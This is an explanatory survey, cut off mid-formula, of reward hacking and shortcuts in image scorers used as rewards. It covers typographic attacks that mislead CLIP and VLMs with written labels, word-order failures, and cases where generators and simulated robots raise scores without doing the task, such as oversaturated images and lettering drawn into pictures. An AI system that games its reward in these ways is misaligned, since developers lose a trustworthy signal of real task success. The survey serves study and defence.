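# Visual and semantic shortcuts in vision-language and image-quality reward models

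## How learned image scorers serve as rewards, and what a shortcut is

An image scorer is a neural network that takes an image or a video, usually with a text, and returns a number for how good the picture is or how well it matches the text. Developers use these scores as rewards in two kinds of training. Simulated agents and robots learn tasks from camera images that a scorer grades, and text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, learn to produce pictures with high scores. Developers use scorers because people cannot rate every image that a training run produces, and nobody has a simple formula for recognizing "a humanoid robot kneeling", let alone for judging whether a picture is good.

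The score is only a stand-in, however, and training can raise it in ways that have little to do with the task. Vivid colour can raise a picture's score whether or not the picture matches the prompt, and a robot can collect reward for a half-finished task that looks finished from the camera's angle.

### Reinforcement learning and the four kinds of scorer

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives an observation of the environment's state (here, an image) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase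 the expected return. The reward is the only part of this procedure that refers to the task.

The simplest learned reward for images comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. CLIP learned from images with their captions: training moved the embeddings of a matching pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. A cosine reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a task description l and a camera image i as

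reward = (text(l) · image(i)) / (‖text(l)‖ ‖image(i)‖).

The developer only has to write one sentence describing the task and needs no other data. A refinement called goal-baseline regularisation adds a second sentence describing the neutral scene.

An aesthetic scorer is a small predictor that takes an image's CLIP embedding and estimates how people would rate the image's looks. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such scorer as a feed-forward network over CLIP features. The scorer does not use the prompt, so it does not penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong object.

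A preference scorer learns from choices instead of ratings. People see two images for the same prompt and pick one, and the scorer has to assign numbers that reproduce the picks. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set it out for a prompt c, a chosen image A and a rejected image B:

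P(A beats B | c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the scorer's output. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), averaged over the recorded choices, and so widens the chosen image's lead. The formula uses only score differences, so the scores have no natural zero.

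Preference scorers differ mainly in the network they start from and the number of votes they learn from. HPSv2 and PickScore start from CLIP, ImageReward from a similar model called BLIP, and HPSv3 from a much larger vision-language model. ImageReward's data set has about 120,000 pairs, and HPSv3's has more than a million. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer that learned from around five million votes on images from over a hundred generators.

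The last kind is the VLM judge. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together, and many VLMs can answer questions in words. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." Their score, VQAScore, is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes":

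score = P("Yes" | image, question).

The probability gives a graded reward, while the answer alone would give only yes or no. One reason for the method was a weakness of CLIP, whose text encoder tends to ignore word order and so confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. The method is still in use. *DEPICT* (2026) takes one component of its score from the same question.

### How a generator learns from a score

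Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion or flow models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the common recipe. In pretraining, the developer takes a real image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, and blends the two:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, for a random t between 0 and 1.

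The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until it reaches t = 0. Diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise along the way, but basic flow samplers do not. Either way, each prompt yields a distribution of pictures, because the result depends on the noise drawn.

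Reward fine-tuning shifts that distribution towards high scores. The standard objective is

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref),

the average score of the generator's pictures minus a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the generator's distribution p moves away from p_ref, the distribution of the model before fine-tuning, and β sets its weight. With β at zero, only the score counts.

Two training routes lead towards this objective, and they need different things from the scorer. Policy-gradient methods need only the number. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as a decision: the half-noisy picture is the state, the slightly cleaner picture is the action, and the score arrives when the picture is finished. The gradient of the average score is then

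∇E[r(x)] = E[(r(x) − b) · ∇log p(x)].

The generator makes a batch of pictures and the scorer gives each one a score. The update raises the probability of the steps that produced pictures scoring above a baseline b, often the batch average, and lowers the probability of the rest. The update uses only the score, not the scorer's inner workings, so anything that returns a number can serve as the reward, even the size of the compressed image file. The drawback is statistical noise, because a single score is used to adjust a long chain of steps.

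Back-propagation through the scorer uses more information. The scorer is a network, so it has a gradient, which gives how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. The chain rule extends this gradient back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Uehara and colleagues rate this route as much faster, but it requires a differentiable scorer and a lot of memory. Developers often save memory by following the gradient through only the last few steps. In 2023, DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the first route, and DRaFT used back-propagation.

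The choice between back-propagation and policy gradients may affect how readily training exploits faults in the scorer. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that back-propagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture. A policy gradient method doesn't compute that gradient and, because it relies on random samples, follows it only on average. *ReDiF* compares the two methods for training a generator to work in fewer steps, with a reward for matching the picture that the slower original made from the same noise. Both methods used the same rewards, starting weights and budget. Quality was measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. With CLIP alone in the reward, policy gradients reached 27.4 on the COCO image set, against 31.8 for back-propagation.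 On small ImageNet pictures the figures were 18.8 and 21.7, a gap not much wider than the variation between runs.

This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the back-propagation runs also used a shortened backward pass and a sampler without randomness. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained with policy gradients past their fixed budget, the reward could also keep rising while visible flaws developed in the pictures.

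### Shortcuts, reward hacking and mode collapse

A shortcut is a feature that correlated with success in the scorer's training data but that an agent or a generator can produce without succeeding. Suppose the people who compared pictures tended to pick vivid ones, and the vivid ones also tended to be better in other ways. A scorer that favors vividness will predict their choices well, but a generator can raise its score by making pictures more vivid without otherwise improving them.

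The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) rises while the intended goal is not met or gets worse. For images, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a working definition in which scores rise but people judge the images to be of lower quality or dislike the patterns in them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation later pushes the outputs into regions that the scorer's training data hardly covered, where superficial features dominate the score. They also argue that these features win because they are easier to produce than success at the task.

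Training can favour a shortcut over the true goal, even when the shortcut has less weight in the score, if the shortcut is easier to improve. Suppose a scorer gives each picture 0.7q + 0.3c, where q is how well the picture fulfils the prompt and c is how vivid it is. The true goal is q alone, which the scorer weights more than twice as heavily as c. Raising q by one unit takes 4 units of training effort, raising c by one unit takes 1, and 4 units of effort are available. Using them all on q adds 0.7 to the score, while using them all on c raises c by four units and adds 1.2. Any split adds an amount in between, so training that maximises the score puts all the effort into vividness and leaves q unchanged.

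The outcome depends on each feature's weight divided by the effort needed to raise it by one unit. This ratio is 0.175 points per unit of effort for q and 0.3 for c. Prompt fulfilment would win only if raising it by one unit took less than about 2.3 units of effort. A developer could not see this from the weights alone.

Mode collapse often accompanies reward hacking but is a different failure, in which the generator's outputs narrow to a few near-identical high-scoring images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports recurring styles, colours and visual templates under preference scorers. Mode collapse does not require a faulty scorer, because the average reward scores each image separately. A thousand copies of the best zebra image therefore average at least as high a score as a thousand different zebra images. In the terms of Passaro and colleagues, the expected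 reward is linear in the generator's distribution and has no term that favours variety.

### Noisy scores, incomplete scores and wrong features

People who call a scorer unreliable may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

The errors in a noisy score have no consistent direction. Human choices are inconsistent, and Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73%. If the resulting errors fall evenly on good and bad pictures, they cancel over many samples, so they slow training without biasing it. In the invented example, adding a random amount to every score would leave the average gains at 0.7 and 1.2. Collecting more votes per pair reduces this kind of error.

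However, the training algorithm can magnify small errors. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, scores a group of pictures for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. A group whose scores differ only in the third decimal place therefore produces updates as large as a group with real differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this amplification as a cause of reward hacking. In its test with HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160, with severe over-saturation. Random differences alone would not have pushed the pictures steadily towards over-saturation, so some of the small score differences must have correlated with colour.

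An incomplete score leaves out something that matters. The preference scorers in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* capture visual quality, composition and aesthetics but do not explicitly check whether the picture follows the prompt, and the training recipe adds separate scores for that. Hong and colleagues found that several established scorers were close to or below chance at preferring a clean image to one with malformed objects. In the example, this is like having a third quality, well-formed hands, with a weight of zero. The score does not reward bad hands, but hands will get worse wherever neglecting them makes it easier to improve colour. Only adding a term to the score would help, because more accurate estimates of q and c would still leave hands out.

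A score can also reward a feature other than the goal, as the term 0.3c does. Su and colleagues trace this problem to the way people collect preference data, because the two pictures in a pair often differ in style, visible flaws and correctness at once. They split the score into a part that depends only on the picture and a remainder that depends on how well the picture matches the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the sum of the two, so a scorer can fit the votes using the picture's appearance while neglecting the match.

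Collecting more votes of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people among the features that standard scorers overweight. A remedy has to change what is being compared. Su and colleagues add pairs of one image and two prompts, so the part of the score that depends only on the image's appearance cancels exactly.

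### Test accuracy and behaviour under training

Developers usually judge a scorer by its accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed test set that it ranks the same way people did. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a study of language models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that this figure can mislead because the scorer rates only the current model's outputs during training, and these may be quite different from those in the test set.

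The invented scorer can rank every test pair correctly and still favour the worse picture in training. Suppose the better picture in each test pair leads by exactly one unit of q, and the two pictures differ by at most two units of c. Even when the worse picture has two more units of c, the better one wins by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the scorer's accuracy is 100%. If training then produces a picture with four extra units of c and no extra q, the scorer ranks it above a picture with one extra unit of q, by 1.2 to 0.7.

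Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a scorer that orders outputs perfectly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model is likely to produce. In that case, a far less accurate scorer can be more effective for training.

Nor do all errors have the same effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by what they do to training:

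- Harmful errors draw the model towards poor outputs or slow its improvement.
- Benign errors have almost no influence, for instance because they concern outputs that the model hardly ever produces.
- Beneficial errors mark down mediocre outputs around which training would otherwise stall.

The proof that errors on rare outputs are benign requires those outputs to have an initial probability below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The guarantee therefore weakens in longer runs, which matters for shortcuts. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm. These measures usually correlated with the outcome of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Both studies concern language models and prove their main theorems for simplified policies. They give reasons for caution with images but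 include no image measurements.

A similar result holds for the image scorer HPSv3, which began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. Su and colleagues report that preference training raised its accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs from 56.6% to 66.8%. But its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match a picture to the correct one of two captions that use the same words in a different order, and where guessing would give 50%. On a test of spatial relations, it fell from 97.0% to 85.9%. The scorer had improved on the usual measure but become worse at recognising whether a picture matches its description.

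In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, against two scorers, HPSv3 and their own DiT-Reward. HPSv3 is built on a VLM and DiT-Reward on an image generator, but both learned from the same mixture of preference data. Their accuracies were close on the benchmark with the newest images, at 76.9% for HPSv3 and 77.6% for DiT-Reward. Reward hacking became visible in both runs at around step 1,020. Training against HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. Training against DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better, but it could produce muted colours, stray faces and a weaker match with the prompt. In the DiT-Reward run, the average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06, and it was still rising after ratings from two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, had peaked.

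## What CLIP was found to misread before it became a reward (2021–2022)

Many image scorers are built on CLIP and can inherit its errors. By the end of 2022, researchers had documented two weaknesses that matter for rewards. Text in an image can influence CLIP more than the objects shown, and CLIP's score often changes little when words in a description are swapped. These studies mostly used CLIP to classify or match existing images rather than for training.

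### Written words that outweigh objects

CLIP can classify images without extra training. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "an image of an apple", and CLIP assigns the image to the category whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed early that the network was learning to read. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in its image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Some neurons responded to a subject in almost any form. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Few neurons have such a clear subject, however. Gandelsman and colleagues later found, in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, that each neuron corresponds to several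 concepts, which are often unrelated.

Since text could activate the same CLIP neurons as objects, Goh and colleagues put misleading labels on household items. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). OpenAI's own summary, *Multimodal neurons*, points out that this takes only pen and paper.

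In a larger test, researchers pasted words onto photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the classifier's first choice was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" pasted over the picture, it gave pizza 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%. The most effective words changed the result for up to 97% of photographs while altering about 7% of the pixels, but one text did so for only 36%.

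*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests why CLIP confuses written words with the objects they name. Text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, so training on web images does little to teach a network to separate the two. The network can therefore use the word as a shortcut for recognizing the object, which fails when someone writes the word where the object is absent.

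To measure the overlap between how CLIP represents written words and the things they name, Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether its image encoder alone could match a photograph with a picture of the right word. It picked the right word from 1,000 ImageNet categories 10.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The image encoder could also match pictures of nonsense strings to the text encoder's embeddings of the same strings, although those strings were probably not in the training data. Part of the embedding therefore seems to represent spelling separately from meaning.

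Given that separation, Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove the spelling information from the embedding. They trained a projection, a fixed matrix that keeps some directions of the embedding and discards others. The projection raised accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels from 49.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%.

### How text reaches the embedding

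In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how text in an image is processed by CLIP's image encoder. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and its final value becomes the image embedding. Attention heads, small components in every layer, do this by copying information from some tokens to others.

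Hufe and colleagues first trained two simple classifiers on each layer's summary token, one to predict the object in the picture and the other to predict a word pasted onto it. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to predict in the first half of the network, but accuracy then rose sharply and passed 99% at the last layer in every model tested.

The next step was to find the heads responsible. For each head, Hufe and colleagues computed

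text score = (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches),

summed over 10,000 photographs with text added at a known position. "Attention" here means the weight that the summary token gives to a patch when the head copies information into it. In the smallest encoder, a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network.

Hufe and colleagues went down the ranking and switched off each head if doing so improved accuracy on pictures with pasted words and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures within one percentage point of the original. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the summary token to zero and left the patch tokens alone. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads and did no retraining.

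Editing the encoders raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points across five encoder sizes and three sets of real photographs with misleading labels. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose or fell by less than one point. The largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, in recognising aircraft types. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, the smallest encoder improved from 53.9% to 85.0%, but the next size up improved only from 50.6% to 60.6%. On another set of labelled objects, the edited encoders still misclassified 27% to 38% of the pictures.

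A further experiment supports a causal role for these heads. When Hufe and colleagues made the heads attend less to the patches and more to the summary token itself, the pasted words had less influence. The head with the highest text score in the smallest encoder also reacted to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs, so even text that isn't meant to mislead can trigger it. Changing the heads' attention protects only the summary token, but many VLMs that answer in words also use the patch tokens, which still carry the text.

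### Word order, relations and negation

The other weakness concerns descriptions. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built 400 examples by hand. Each has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the same sentence with tree and cart exchanged. Let s(C, I) be the model's score for caption C and image I, with C₀ belonging to I₀ and C₁ to I₁. The model finds the right image for each caption if

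s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).

A similar pair of conditions tests whether it finds the right caption for each image.

| | Right caption for each image | Right image for each caption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Guessing | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |

A reward compares images against a fixed text, so the middle column is the closest to how training uses CLIP. A model that prefers the same image for both captions always fails, so its score there can fall below the guessing rate. In a small subset where both images came from the same photo series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting, CLIP never found the right image for both captions. Camera frames from a single simulated scene are similar to each other in the same way.

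Winoground measures more than sensitivity to word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) argues that some examples also require common sense or involve pictures and phrasing that are difficult in themselves. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites estimates that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger and narrower test, with more than 50,000 cases. A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. Given a picture and two captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog", CLIP picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was generally near chance on positional relations. It scored 62% when one caption swapped the properties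 of two objects, for instance by turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door.

CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. When it had to pick the original caption out of five options, four of them scrambled versions, it succeeded 46% of the time on one image set and 59% on another, compared with 20% for guessing. Other models had different weaknesses. BLIP, from which ImageReward starts, assigned properties to the right objects in 88% of cases but was right only 56% of the time on relations expressed by verbs.

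Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, explains much of this. It takes a batch of images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. For image j, the loss is

−log( exp(s(j, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(j, k)) ),

where s(j, k) is the scaled similarity between image j and caption k. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores far above the other captions in the batch. Suppose the batch contains a horse eating grass, two boats in a harbour and a birthday cake. The word "horse" is enough to identify the first caption. The loss would compare the picture with "the grass is eating the horse" only if that sentence were also in the batch, and it almost never is. Ignoring word order therefore costs the network very little.

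Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the words in the captions of two standard image collections. Most models still found the right caption for a picture almost as well. A model could therefore score high on the usual retrieval test without using word order.

The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included, for each caption, a version with two nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped. They also added images that CLIP considered similar. If the swapped caption scores as high as the true one, the fraction inside the logarithm is at most one half, so the loss cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69, until the network scores the true caption higher. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on properties, and from 46% to 86% on one of the scrambled-caption tests. Performance on ordinary classification and retrieval held up. Some of the gain may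 come from practice on similar examples, because the training and test captions were altered in much the same ways.

Negation is a related problem. "The robot is kneeling, not standing" and "the robot is standing, not kneeling" contain the same words, so a model that treats a caption as a bag of words cannot tell them apart. Contrastive training probably helps little here either, since captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. The tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues swap and scramble words but do not isolate negation. Tests of agent rewards began to include it in 2024.

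### Where the weaknesses stood in 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders still respond to writing in images, though how strongly varies widely. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, taken next to handwritten notes with unrelated words. Each photograph has a matching version with the writing covered. The models had to choose between the object and the written word. The writing reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models that, like CLIP, compare embeddings.

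OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the worst. The accuracy of one widely used version, ViT-L-14, fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. Since there were only two options, it chose the written word more often than the object. ViT-H-14, trained on the public LAION-2B data set, scored 63.0%. The drop in accuracy was not clearly related to model size, but encoders that cut the image into smaller patches tended to do worse.

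Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different collections. An encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7% on the pictures with writing. One trained on only the image-caption pairs from that collection with high similarity under OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.2%. Filtering with CLIP seems to have passed its weakness on to the new encoder, plausibly because pictures with their own caption written in them get high similarity and so survive the filter. SCAM did not test preference scorers, and training on human choices may strengthen or weaken their response to text.

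VLMs that answer in words often do better. On the same photographs, GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8. LLaVA models, which all use the same OpenAI image encoder, improved from 58% to 85% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. A larger language model can make up for some of the encoder's weakness, though the pattern was not consistent across model families.

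High accuracy on SCAM does not rule out failures with other text. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 99.1% of the SCAM questions correctly but only 54.8% on a set where a VLM had written misleading text to suit each picture. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, fell from 78.7% to 4.5%. The errors came mainly from the text's meaning. In tests with two other VLMs, accuracy was 89% on clean pictures and 57% with misleading text. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy to 65%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 87%.

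Lu and colleagues make two copies of a picture, replace the suspicious text in each with a different irrelevant text, and accept a new answer only if both copies lead to it. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the text had caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. It also hurt tasks that require reading, where one VLM's performance fell to about 80% of its original level. The same trade-off would affect a scorer for image generators, because some prompts ask for a sign with particular words.

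CLIP's weakness with word order has also persisted. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates it in the comparison between image and text embeddings, which is what a cosine reward uses, and not in either embedding alone. VLMs that answer in words can be much better with word order, but HPSv3 got worse on Winoground after preference training, which shows that a scorer can lose some of this ability.

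### Planted cues and discovered cues

In nearly all the typographic tests, a person or a program added the misleading text to the picture. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) report in *Not What You Asked For* that misleading labels placed in a scene led a simulated household robot using CLIP to pick up and deliver the wrong objects.

Optimising a picture against CLIP can produce the same cue without an outsider adding it. Materzyńska and colleagues also used CLIP to steer an image generator, starting from a random picture and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the cosine between its embedding and the prompt's. The procedure included no instruction to produce lettering, yet pictures for prompts such as "peas" and "police" contained letters from the word along with matching objects. When the researchers computed the score using the projection without spelling information, the rate of detected words fell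 close to zero. The lettering had appeared because it raised the score. In 2023, a generator trained against a learned scorer similarly wrote number words into its pictures.

Hufe and colleagues did not test their edited encoders against inputs optimised to defeat them, reasoning that typographic attacks are not differentiable. That is true when a person chooses a word for a label, but a generator trained by back-propagation through the scorer adjusts pixels and can follow a gradient towards letter shapes. Higher accuracy on fixed photographs therefore does not establish that an edited encoder would be reliable as a reward.

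The cues a policy or generator learns to exploit also depend on what it can produce. An image generator can draw letters, whereas a simulated robot arm usually can't write but can put objects in the wrong arrangement. If the reward barely separates "the cup is on the plate" from "the plate is on the cup", training will tend to settle on whichever arrangement is easier to reach.

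## CLIP similarity as the reward for simulated agents (2022–2023)

### First uses with robots and in Minecraft

CLIP's difficulty with spatial relations became a practical problem when researchers used it to train robots. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) rewarded simulated agents with the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the camera image and the goal sentence. This worked for balancing a double pendulum. The resulting policy did slightly better than one trained on a hand-written reward, possibly because that reward had not been tuned for learning from images.

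The same method failed at pushing, stacking and placing objects. When the goal was a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects got closer but dipped in the picture where they were closest. An agent maximising this score would stop short of the goal.

CLIP could still identify the objects, so Mahmoudieh and colleagues used it only for that. They computed which part of the picture contributed most to CLIP's match with a phrase such as "red block", and took that point as the block's position. Simple rules then turned the positions into captions. For example, one object is left of another if its horizontal coordinate is smaller. They then trained a new CLIP-style scorer on these captions. It gave a reward of 1 if the goal sentence matched the picture better than the alternative sentences did, and 0 otherwise. On all three tasks, policies trained with this reward did as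 well as policies rewarded using the objects' true positions. But the method is less general than plain CLIP, because the developer has to supply the object names and the rules in advance and, for some relations, extra camera views.

The block graphics of the game Minecraft look little like the photographs CLIP learned from, so Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained CLIP further on 640,000 short gameplay clips, each paired with what the player was saying at the time. The resulting scorer, MineCLIP, compares a task description with the agent's last 16 frames, so it can respond to motion as well as to a single view.

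For eight tasks with a success test built into the game, agents received the MineCLIP score plus a reward for succeeding. Compared with agents given a hand-written reward, they succeeded more often at hunting cows (83.5% of attempts versus 48.3%) but less often at shearing sheep (12.1% versus 52.3%). Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across the eight tasks, but with so few tasks and such varied results, this is weak evidence that the two rewards are equally good.

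Agents guided by the original CLIP never succeeded at any of the eight Minecraft tasks. When fighting a spider, agents rewarded only for success won 47.8% of the time, so CLIP's guidance was worse than none on that task. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP failed because Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones.

Four other tasks, such as digging a hole, had no built-in test, so MineCLIP both supplied the reward and labelled each attempt a success or failure. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with people's on 100 successful and 100 failed recordings per task. But if an agent had found some behaviour that MineCLIP misclassified as digging a hole, the error would have raised both the agent's reward and its reported success rate.

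### Goal-baseline regularisation

To avoid this kind of additional training, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP as released, with a cosine reward. One difficulty is that an image embedding represents the whole picture, including the floor, the lighting and the camera angle, while the task concerns only the robot's pose. Goal-baseline regularisation is an optional step meant to remove the irrelevant information.

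The developer writes two sentences, a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and a baseline such as "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be their embeddings and s the embedding of the camera image, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the regularisation. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the cosine reward.

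Splitting s into two parts shows what α does. Let p = proj(s) and let q = s − p be the remainder, which is at right angles to the line. Then

R = 1 − ½‖p − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖q‖².

The first deduction depends on how far the picture is from the goal along the line. The second depends on everything else in the picture and shrinks to zero as α approaches 1.

An invented example uses the three-coordinate embeddings b = (1, 0, 0), g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and s = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The third coordinate represents the background, which the sentences embedded as b and g don't mention. At α = 0, the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.768. The projection of s is (0.816, 0.552, 0), which is 92% of the way from b to g, so the reward at α = 1 is 1 − ½ × 0.00256, or about 0.999. At α = 0.5, it is 0.941.

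An agent learns from differences between rewards, so a higher reward does not help by itself. Regularisation helps when the background changes. Suppose the robot keeps its pose but the background component disappears, so that s becomes (0.781, 0.625, 0) after rescaling. The cosine reward rises from 0.768 to more than 0.999, while the reward at α = 1 changes by less than 0.001. Without regularisation, an agent could collect that extra reward just by moving to a spot with a plainer background.

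But the projection removes everything off the line, even if it matters for the task. If the third coordinate recorded that the robot was losing its balance, a robot toppling over with bent knees would get the same reward at α = 1 as one kneeling steadily. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

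Full regularisation also makes the reward depend only on the embedding's position along the line. Any change in the image that shifts the embedding in that direction counts as progress, whether it is a bent knee or different shading.

### A humanoid trained from single sentences

The main experiment used a humanoid robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Rocamonde and colleagues chose eight poses, wrote one sentence for each and kept the first wording they tried. They trained for 10 million steps per task, in 100-step episodes, with the largest public CLIP model and no regularisation.

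| Task | Success rate | What counted as the pose |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% | Both knees on the floor, without losing balance |
| Lotus position | 100% | Seated, knees on the floor and outwards, feet inwards |
| Standing up | 100% | Upright without falling |
| Arms raised | 100% | Standing with both arms up |
| Doing the splits | 100% | On the floor with legs stretched to the sides |
| Hands on hips | 64% | Standing, hands on the hips and not on the chest |
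| Standing on one leg | 0% | Balanced, with only one leg touching the floor |
| Arms crossed | 0% | Standing, arms crossed and not just hands touching |

The simulator has no formula for most of these poses, so one of the authors watched 100 episodes per task and estimated how long the robot held the pose, to the nearest quarter of the episode. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Rocamonde and colleagues call this protocol very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that others could judge.

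For each task, the rater also saw only the saved version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. A success rate of 100% therefore does not show how often training succeeds.

The failures have different likely causes. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. A robot with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences. If so, ordinary standing was a shortcut that earned nearly the full reward without the harder part of the task. Regularisation didn't help with any of the three tasks. Results were about the same at α = 0.2 and worse at higher values.

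For kneeling, the researchers also compared four CLIP models of different sizes. They labelled a set of pictures as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how far each model's rewards disagreed with the labels, using a measure called EPIC distance. For a goal that is either reached or not, it comes down to

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

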